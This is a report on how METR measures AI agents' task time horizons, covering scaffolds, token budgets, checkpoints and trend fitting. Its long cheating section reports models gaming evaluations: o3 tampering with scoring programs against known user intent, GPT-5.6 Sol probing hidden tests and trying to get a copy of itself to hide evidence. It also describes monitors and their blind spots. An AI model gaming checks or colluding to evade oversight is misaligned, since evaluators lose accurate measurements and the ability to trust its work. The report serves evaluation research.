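METR uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time horizon estimates. With ReAct, the model takes an action, such as running a command, sees the result, and repeats. Triframe adds steps before each action: one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

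METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. METR's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe. Using the same scaffold for every model would therefore disadvantage some of them.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding products that developers use every day. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a main loop, but the model can start extra agents to search through code or plan its next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have optimized these products for their own models, while METR has not specifically optimized ReAct or Triframe for any developer's models.

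In a LessWrong discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter described a general consensus that GPT models perform best in Codex. Another replied that METR had already tested this and found no significant difference.

### Codex and Claude Code compared with METR's scaffolds

In METR's first published comparison of Codex with its own scaffold, in November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of less than one hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working. METR also tried a simple scaffold with autocompaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that a model can continue for longer. The simple scaffold also did worse than METR's main one, though METR had spent much less time improving it.

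For technical reasons, METR could not run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as its main test, but it expected the results to be reasonably comparable. Changing from TH1 to TH1.1 moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so different tasks could explain part of the gap of at least 2.7 times, but probably not all of it.

In February, METR (2026) made a more careful comparison using its new task suite and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex. It ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, adding messages showing the model how many tokens it had left, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR then read the records of attempts at tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected the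 scores.

Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is practically a tie. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of samples. This favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, which would require Codex to be ahead in fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of samples. If the comparison had a standard error of 0.4 doublings, for example, 14.5% would correspond to GPT-5 having a horizon about a quarter shorter with Codex than with Triframe.

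This is decent evidence that METR was not missing a large improvement. METR searched for technical faults only where the products had done badly, so its corrections could help them but not its own scaffolds. But METR thought that small changes to Codex and Claude Code, such as instructions not to give up early, could make the agents moderately better. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 did, but doubted that this would more than double the horizon.

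The attempts suggest why the products had no clear advantage. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other attempts, it used most of its limited number of queries on a script that did not print the results.

People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and can correct mistakes like these, whereas METR's agents work alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much either product helps a programmer who checks its work along the way.

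### How much scaffolds matter elsewhere

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffolds for each of three models on AI research and development tasks. The choice of scaffold changed a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035 and its average score by up to 0.055. METR's horizon depends on the share of all attempts that succeed, so a scaffold that makes a model more consistent can lengthen its horizon even if the model solves no new tasks.

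*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a much larger effect on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. Switching scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points on the harder questions. One scaffold, much like Triframe, divided the work between planners, actors and raters. On the harder questions, it beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's or Google's, the reverse of METR's preliminary finding for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast is a good reason to retest scaffolds for each new model.

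The slope of METR's curve shows roughly how much such differences would change a horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising the success rate from 50% to 58% on tasks at its horizon, with the same change in odds at every other task length, would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long. Raising it to 78% would make the horizon almost five times as long. An effect as large as the one on GAIA would therefore change the horizon a great deal, but METR has not found one that favours the developers' products.

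Codex is not generally a bad scaffold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents try to improve small language models through further training, the model did better with Codex than with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. This fits METR's suspicion that Codex was a poor match for its particular tasks. Technical faults may also have contributed to the very low November result, since METR found some when it tested Codex again in February.

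### The horizon at different token budgets

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used until then. The budget was this large partly because OpenAI's interface had no setting for generating several responses at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action.

METR checks whether a token budget is large enough by recalculating the horizon as if it had stopped every attempt earlier. To calculate the horizon at 5 million tokens, for example, it counts any attempt still running after 5 million tokens as a failure. If the horizon is still rising at the full budget, the model might have done better with more tokens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made productive use of its tokens, but its horizon rose only modestly after 5 million.

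The curve doesn't show exactly how a model would have performed with a budget of 5 million tokens, because it might have worked faster if told it had fewer tokens. Some curves also rise suddenly near the end, when the scaffold reminds the model to submit its answer. Part of that rise may come from models submitting working solutions they already had.

METR warns against comparing the number of tokens different models use, because the count also depends on the scaffold and the developer's interface. Vats and Golev found that the choice of scaffold could change the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A model whose performance levels off at 2 million tokens is therefore not necessarily more efficient than one whose performance levels off at 5 million.

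METR's token budgets have also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 million tokens per attempt, while o3 apparently had 16 million. METR chose 2 million because it seemed high enough not to restrict performance. If it did restrict performance, the earlier time horizon estimates were too low and some of the apparent progress came from larger budgets.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports much larger effects in cybersecurity. The table compares them with METR's results for software tasks.

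| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 million | 32 million | modest rise in 50% horizon |
| METR: Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | 8 million | 32 million | 50% horizon barely changed |
| AISI: one recent model, cybersecurity | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
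| AISI: best models, cybersecurity | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| AISI: two software benchmarks | 1 million | 10 million | performance rose by about 25% |

Part of the difference is that METR's smaller budgets were already two to three times AISI's 2.5 million tokens, so there was less to gain from raising them. The type of task may matter too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported gains from larger budgets in March 2026, noted that METR's results suggested the same might not hold for all software tasks.

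The way an evaluator runs the test can also determine where the curve levels off. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In the cybersecurity tests and half of the others, they were told whether each answer was right, which makes it more useful to keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues also point out that poor handling of a long record or a limit on the number of steps can make a curve level off early. A flat curve with METR's scaffold therefore shows that more tokens would not help much with that scaffold, but another scaffold might make better use of them.

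METR's reassuring result also comes from models with fairly short horizons. For each of 211 METR tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed rose with the time a human would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so a 16-hour task would need roughly 7 to 16 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task took 2 million tokens, the 16-hour task would take 14 to 32 million, and METR's entire token budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 32 million.

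A fixed token budget is therefore likely to underestimate the strongest models' horizons, especially on suites with very long tasks such as TH2. It can also make progress look too slow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

AISI's 2.5-million-token cap makes models look weaker than they are, but it keeps their results comparable. AISI says that without the cap, success rates on its cybersecurity suite become too high to calculate a time horizon.

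### Early and final checkpoints

A time horizon measured on an early checkpoint will usually be shorter than the released model's, because developers keep training and correcting a model before release. Nobody has published horizons for both an early and a final checkpoint of the same model on METR's tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A bug in a checkpoint could also distort the measured time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR collected its main results after OpenAI warned it of a possible bug, so the published horizon was probably unaffected.

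A later checkpoint of the same model can be noticeably more capable. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. METR's chart includes only an early version of Mythos Preview, so the finished model may well have had a longer time horizon.

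In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Some of that improvement may have come before Mythos Preview was finished, so the comparison could overstate the progress between the two releases.

A finished model can still score below its ability if its safety restrictions lead it to refuse some tasks. METR's suite includes cybersecurity problems, and a refusal would count as a failure, which is one reason the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol was useful. METR also had OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex, but its published evaluation used ReAct (METR, 2026). The choice of scaffold may have affected how often the model cheated as well as its ability to solve the tasks, since METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence cheating.

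## Cheating, and how scoring it changes the result

In June 2026, METR calculated three 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270. The only difference between the calculations was how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

### Why a few false successes matter so much

A strong model's horizon depends heavily on how often it succeeds at the longest tasks. Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model cheats on every attempt at one of those five, counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises its success rate across the five by 20 percentage points.

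Under METR's formula, differences like this produce very different horizons. The table shows the horizon that corresponds to each predicted success rate on a 30-hour task, about the longest in the suite. It assumes the shallow slope that METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, about 0.41 per doubling.

| Predicted success on a 30-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 15 hours |
| 50% | 30 hours |
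| 60% | 60 hours |
| 70% | about 125 hours |
| 80% | about 310 hours |

Each additional ten points makes the horizon about twice as long or more, and above 50% there are no tasks long enough to check it against. METR also fits the curve to the shorter tasks, so wrongly counting one task as a pass would not usually move a model down a whole row, but wrongly counting several could.

Cheating also makes human completion time a less reliable measure of how hard a task is to pass. The formula counts a pass on a 30-hour task as evidence that the model can do work that takes a person 30 hours. But getting around the scoring program may be much easier than doing the work, and longer tasks don't necessarily have better-protected scoring programs.

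### Failure, omission or success

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds once without cheating, fails twice, and passes by cheating three times. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is one in six, or 17%. If METR drops those three attempts, the rate is one in three, or 33%. If it counts them as successes, the rate is four in six, or 67%.

Each choice amounts to a guess about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. The model's honest success rate on a task can be written as

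honest success rate = s + c × q

where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded honestly, *c* is the share that passed by cheating, and *q* is the chance that the model would otherwise have succeeded on those attempts. Counting them as failures sets *q* to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping them assumes that *q* equals the model's success rate on its other attempts.

METR normally counts clear cases of cheating as failures. A customer who asks for a faster program gets nothing useful from one that only fools the timer, and a developer should not be able to lengthen a model's horizon by training it to find loopholes. The rule also fits the human results that models are compared with. METR paid people more for better scores, yet METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions only one known case of a person cheating in the way models do. METR did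 occasionally see people cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

Dropping cheating attempts makes sense if they reveal nothing about how well the model does without cheating. But if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are mostly ones that were going well, and the estimated time horizon will be too long. A task on which the model always cheats drops out of the calculation.

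Counting cheating as success gives a poor measure of software skill, but it can provide a rough upper limit. If a model's horizon is too short to be dangerous even when every exploit counts as a success, an evaluator doesn't need to decide how to score exploits. Leniency may also be reasonable on some tasks. METR points out that a model may see a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking.

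### o3

METR found cheating in 0.7% of an early o3 version's attempts at HCAST tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task the model eventually cheated in every attempt. METR suggested several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of cheating. The tasks were also harder, and METR used a different scaffold.

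OpenAI put the overall rate of cheating at roughly 1% of attempts. In one RE-Bench task, which asks for a faster version of a calculation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR scored successful cheating as zero, which gave o3 a horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes. OpenAI's summary doesn't include an estimate with cheating allowed. Allowing it would probably have changed the horizon only slightly, because most of the cheating was on RE-Bench, which supplied only seven of the 170 tasks in TH1.

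METR also tested whether o3 misunderstood what it was supposed to do. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

Clearer instructions did not stop o3 from planning to cheat. METR ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several wordings and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original wording and in 19 of 20 when METR asked for methods the task's designer would have intended. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. When METR presented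 the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

METR thinks models learn this behaviour in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. METR's tasks are probably more like that training than like the training that teaches models to follow users' wishes. METR had seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and did not think it was limited to one developer.

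### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

By November 2025, cheating was common enough to noticeably change a time horizon estimate. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to review 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating, about 4% of the 385.

Marking those 14 as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and lowered the top of the 95% confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. That 63-minute drop was about two and a half times the model's measured improvement over GPT-5, whose horizon was 25 minutes shorter than the published 2 hours 42 minutes.

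METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous and the re-scoring fair. It also calculated a more generous estimate by counting all successful cheating as legitimate and leaving out the seven faulty tasks. This gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still regarded as far from concerning. Together, the two changes raised the estimate more than their separate effects would suggest. Removing the faulty tasks had raised the standard estimate by 28%, and the same increase would raise the estimate that counted cheating as success from 3 hours 48 minutes to only about 4 hours 53 minutes. Counting cheating as success left fewer failures, so removing some of them had a larger effect.

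The gap seems to have widened further with GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026. The model's time horizon was reportedly about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. These figures come from an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, which relays an observer's account of METR's preliminary results, so they are less reliable than those in METR's own reports.

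### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR thinks the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can both affect the cheating rate.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Attempts dropped | Cheating as success | Success ÷ failure |
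|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 2 h 45 min | — | about 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (preliminary) | about 5.7 h | — | 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 71 h | over 270 h | over 24 |

The last column depends on more than how often each model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also much closer to the limit of its task suite, where a few extra successes have a larger effect. Even so, the choice of scoring now made a larger difference than several generations of models. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours covers about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

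METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and each has a different weakness. The 270-hour estimate far exceeds the 16 hours that TH1.1 can reliably measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, but the longest task in the suite takes less than a week.

Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. The resulting estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the calculation sets practically no upper limit.

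The 11.3-hour estimate follows METR's usual method and is below the 16-hour limit. Its interval of 5 to 40 hours is proportionally narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but it leaves out the uncertainty that worried METR, about how to score cheating, because the bootstrap scores cheating the same way in every round. The estimate would also place GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, whose estimate is 12 hours, and that order could reflect the newer model's greater tendency to cheat more than lower ability.

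METR therefore judged the model mainly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the behaviour also occurred outside METR's tasks. Transformer reports that OpenAI ran simulations based on its employees' coding work and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. That rate was low, but much higher than GPT-5.5's.

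### What the checks can miss

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. An exploit that gets past this process counts as a success and makes the horizon too long. If reviewers mistake a clever solution for an exploit, the horizon usually comes out too short.

METR looked for cheating by o3 in two ways. On RE-Bench, it checked for implausibly high scores. That doesn't work for many HCAST tasks, which a model can only pass or fail, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the records of those attempts. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench attempts by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitor found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods missed cases independently, the standard estimate would be six cases in total (4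 × 3 / 2), one of which neither method caught. The numbers are tiny, but METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of cheating.

The later GPT-5 monitor caught 95% of the examples of cheating in a test set. At that rate, it would have missed about one case among GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts. But the test set consisted of cheating that METR had already discovered in other models, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar exploits.

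Missing a few cheating attempts could matter more for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same proportional effect on the model's time horizon, overlooking one in ten would raise the 11.3-hour estimate to about 15.5 hours. The real effect would depend on which tasks were involved.

Human review has limits too. Telling a brittle trick from a clever optimization can require careful reading of the code and knowledge of the field. Sometimes it is unclear what counts as cheating. In one task, o3 often tried to read answers stored in the environment, although there were none. METR counted these attempts as cheating.

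The models' private reasoning can help evaluators detect cheating. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR designed a classifier to look for cheating in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR read the 15 highest-scoring records and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. But the reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its output, so the pilot provides little evidence about models that try to hide what they are doing.

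That possibility became more serious with GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that most of the misbehaviour was obvious, but warned that a sharp drop in visible problems in future models could mean they had learned to avoid detection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A real decline would make time horizons easier to interpret, but a lower detection rate alone cannot show that models are cheating less.

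### What the model could have done honestly

Marking cheating as failure understates a model's ability whenever the model could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for an evaluator trying to put an upper limit on dangerous capabilities. METR also checks for deliberate underperformance, which would have a similar effect. It noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs, though it might not have been visible there.

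The size of the understatement depends on *q*, the chance that the model would have succeeded without cheating. If models cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, *q* is low and METR's usual method is nearly right. The high rate of cheating on RE-Bench could mean that the tasks were too hard for o3, but it could equally mean that o3 cheated because it could see the scoring program.

Setting *q* to 0 and to 1 gives approximate lower and upper limits on the honest horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, these are about 2 hours 45 minutes and 3 hours 48 minutes, close enough for METR to reach the same conclusion with either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they are too far apart to be very useful. The limits are approximate because METR may have missed some cheating, and because marking an easy task as failed can flatten a strong model's curve and lengthen its 50% horizon.

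A more direct way to estimate *q* would be to close the loophole and run the same model on the task again. METR recommends a similar repair in training, that developers fix an exploitable scoring program rather than punish the model for using it. In an evaluation, however, each repair takes time, and the model may find another loophole on the next attempt. When METR built TH1.1, it removed or revised tasks with easy ways to cheat, but GPT-5.6 Sol still found enough exploits to make its horizon unusable.

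## Reading one model against the trend

METR judges a new model partly by comparing its horizon with the trend in earlier models. A horizon close to the trend suggests ordinary progress, and one far above it may mean that progress has sped up. But METR has reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025 and a shorter one of about four months starting in 2024, so how unusual a result looks can depend on which trend it is compared with.

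### Fitting the trend

METR uses models that had the longest horizon of any model when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date the developer first announced the model, then finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here, *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date in days, and *a* sets the height of the line. The slope, *b*, is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b*.

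Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, which means horizons become 3.4 times as long each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 4.6 times. The growth rate is similar when calculated from only the first and last models in the data. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019 and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 193 days. The fitted line rises more slowly because o3 lies above it.

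The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues also left out the very short SWAA tasks and fitted a line only to models from 2023 to 2025. That line was about 20% steeper than the trend since 2019, but it still agreed with the earlier results when extended backwards.

The faster trend comes from the most recent models in the paper. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months, though METR later called this the four-month trend. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. The two trends are easy to mix up. Newsroom America, for example, reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, although its main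 result was seven months.

### Why METR chose an exponential

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. Using models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR compared this with a linear trend, in which horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, in which growth keeps speeding up until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. METR reported that the exponential fitted much better than either.

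METR also considered an S-shaped trend that eventually levels off. It saw no evidence that growth was slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data could change the estimated ceiling enormously.

This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The comparison also stops at March 2025, before the models that most strongly suggested acceleration. Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's data and concluded that the data can't distinguish between several possible trajectories. The exponential is a reasonable summary of the past, but other curves could fit the same points and give very different forecasts.

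### o3 above the long-run trend

METR's first estimate for o3, about an hour and a half, came less than two months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 54 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If o3 were on that trend, a result this far from it would occur about six times in a thousand. The finding held when they gave models partial credit. They thought it might mean that progress had been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

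One model above the trend line doesn't show that the slope has changed. Horizons may have jumped once and then kept growing at the old rate. Some readers suspected that the faster growth came from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answers. If so, horizons might double every three or four months on tasks like METR's while progress on more realistic work stayed closer to the seven-month trend.

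Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this objection some support. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

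### GPT-5 as ordinary progress

GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was the longest METR had measured, yet it made some forecasters expect slower progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought models might reach eight hours by then because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was therefore faster than before, but without a very large jump. He also noted that the data would fit a one-time increase at o3 followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

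Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. He gave about a 25% chance to a faster scenario in which models reach an 80% horizon of one month by then, which would require horizons to double every 96 days.

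A reader objected that Greenblatt was concluding too much from one release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, which would make it a poor guide to what the company could build. The objection has some merit because METR's trend uses release dates and horizons but not model size or cost. But Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 covered several models, and GPT-5's horizon was far below the eight hours he had considered possible.

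Greenblatt also discussed whether growth might become faster than exponential. A person who can manage a project lasting several months may already have the skills for one lasting several years, so at some point a small gain in ability could greatly extend a model's horizon. He expected this to matter mainly after models reached an 80% horizon of one month. He saw a 10 to 15% chance that, before then, it would make horizons double twice as fast as his estimate of once every 170 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected faster progress, put the chance at about 35%.

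### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between two trends

In November 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement". METR found that the model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, and within the 95% confidence interval of both.

METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was evidence against a dramatic jump, but it was too imprecise to show which trend was right. In a rough calculation that starts both trends at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes in February 2025, the seven-month trend reaches about 2 hours 10 minutes by November 19, and the four-month trend reaches about 4 hours 10 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, easily includes both.

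### The slope between two models

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 104 days after GPT-5, and its time horizon was 162 minutes, up from 137. That increase is 0.24 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about 430 days, or 14 months. Based on these two models alone, progress would seem to have slowed to half its long-run rate.

Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the doubling times implied by several pairs of models, including two versions of the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

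| Pair | Suite | Days apart | Ratio of horizons | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 104 | 1.2 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 109 | 2.1 | 3.3 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 109 | 1.5 | 6.2 months |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 56 | 2.2 | 1.6 months |

Measurement error is the first reason the answers differ so much. Even if the errors for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max have a correlation of 0.7, the newer model could be weaker than the older one, or time horizons could be doubling about every three months.

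The seven-month and four-month trends also differ by only 0.36 doublings after 104 days, while the margin of error on the difference between the two models is 0.83 doublings in either direction. With the same errors, a single pair of models would need to be about eight months apart for METR to distinguish the two trends.

A line fitted to many models is far more reliable than a line through two. If each model's horizon deviates from the trend independently and with the same spread, 12 models spaced evenly over six years give a slope about 30 times as precise as two models 104 days apart.

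GPT-5's horizon was also at least 21 minutes above the seven-month trend when it came out. The trend was below 2 hours 42 minutes in November, so it must have been below 1 hour 56 minutes at GPT-5's release. The next model could therefore improve on GPT-5 more slowly than the trend and still be on trend.

The last pair in the table shows the same mistake in the other direction. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the horizons of GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (870 minutes), and took this as a sign that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in architecture or training. If Opus 4.6's horizon is changed to METR's corrected 12 hours and GPT-5.2's is left as it was, the implied doubling time is 64 days, though the correction probably affected GPT-5.2 as well.

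### Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as signs of acceleration

Two strong models in a row are better evidence of acceleration than one. Redwood Research made this argument in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which describes Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 as well above expectations. That alone called for only a small change of view, since some models will be larger jumps than others, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations again. The post also estimated that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. In August, Greenblatt had estimated 135 days, or about 4.4 months, so the releases at the end of the year noticeably changed the rate for the whole year.

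The case for acceleration depends a lot on METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. On TH1.1, METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released six months later. This implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months. METR's private tasks alone give an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. The doubling time would then be about six months, close to the long-run trend, provided that GPT-5's horizon changed as little on those tasks as most models' did.

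Cotra thought there was evidence for acceleration beyond the time horizon estimates. Agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. But these projects were unusually well specified, so they are better evidence about easily checked programming than about software work in general.

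### METR's projection to April 2026

METR set an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by projecting the time horizon forward. METR assumed there would be no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had asked about "incremental" development, which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. It later recognized that defining future development by the size of the improvement was somewhat circular, since the size was what it wanted to predict. The new projection covered a fixed period instead, and had three steps:

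1. METR ran a hierarchical bootstrap on its data. Each round produced both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years.
2. It extended each round's horizon forward at that round's growth rate, but started 60 days before the model's release. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similarly capable model in internal use two months earlier.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results. Only 2.5% of the simulated horizons were longer.

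Estimating the horizon and the growth rate together was important because the choice of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. Easy tasks in a round raise the starting horizon but not necessarily the growth rate.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The table compares it with simple extrapolations from 2 hours 42 minutes to mid-April.

| Method | Horizon in mid-April 2026 |
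|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, no shift | about 4 h 20 min |
| Four-month doubling, no shift | about 6 h 15 min |
| Seven-month doubling, 60-day shift | about 5 h 20 min |
| Four-month doubling, 60-day shift | about 8 h 45 min |
| METR's 97.5th percentile | 13 h 25 min |

Horizons would have to double about every three months to get from the best estimate to METR's limit, even with the 60-day shift. They would have to double only every five to six months from the top of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes. The limit is therefore high in large part because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's own horizon is uncertain.

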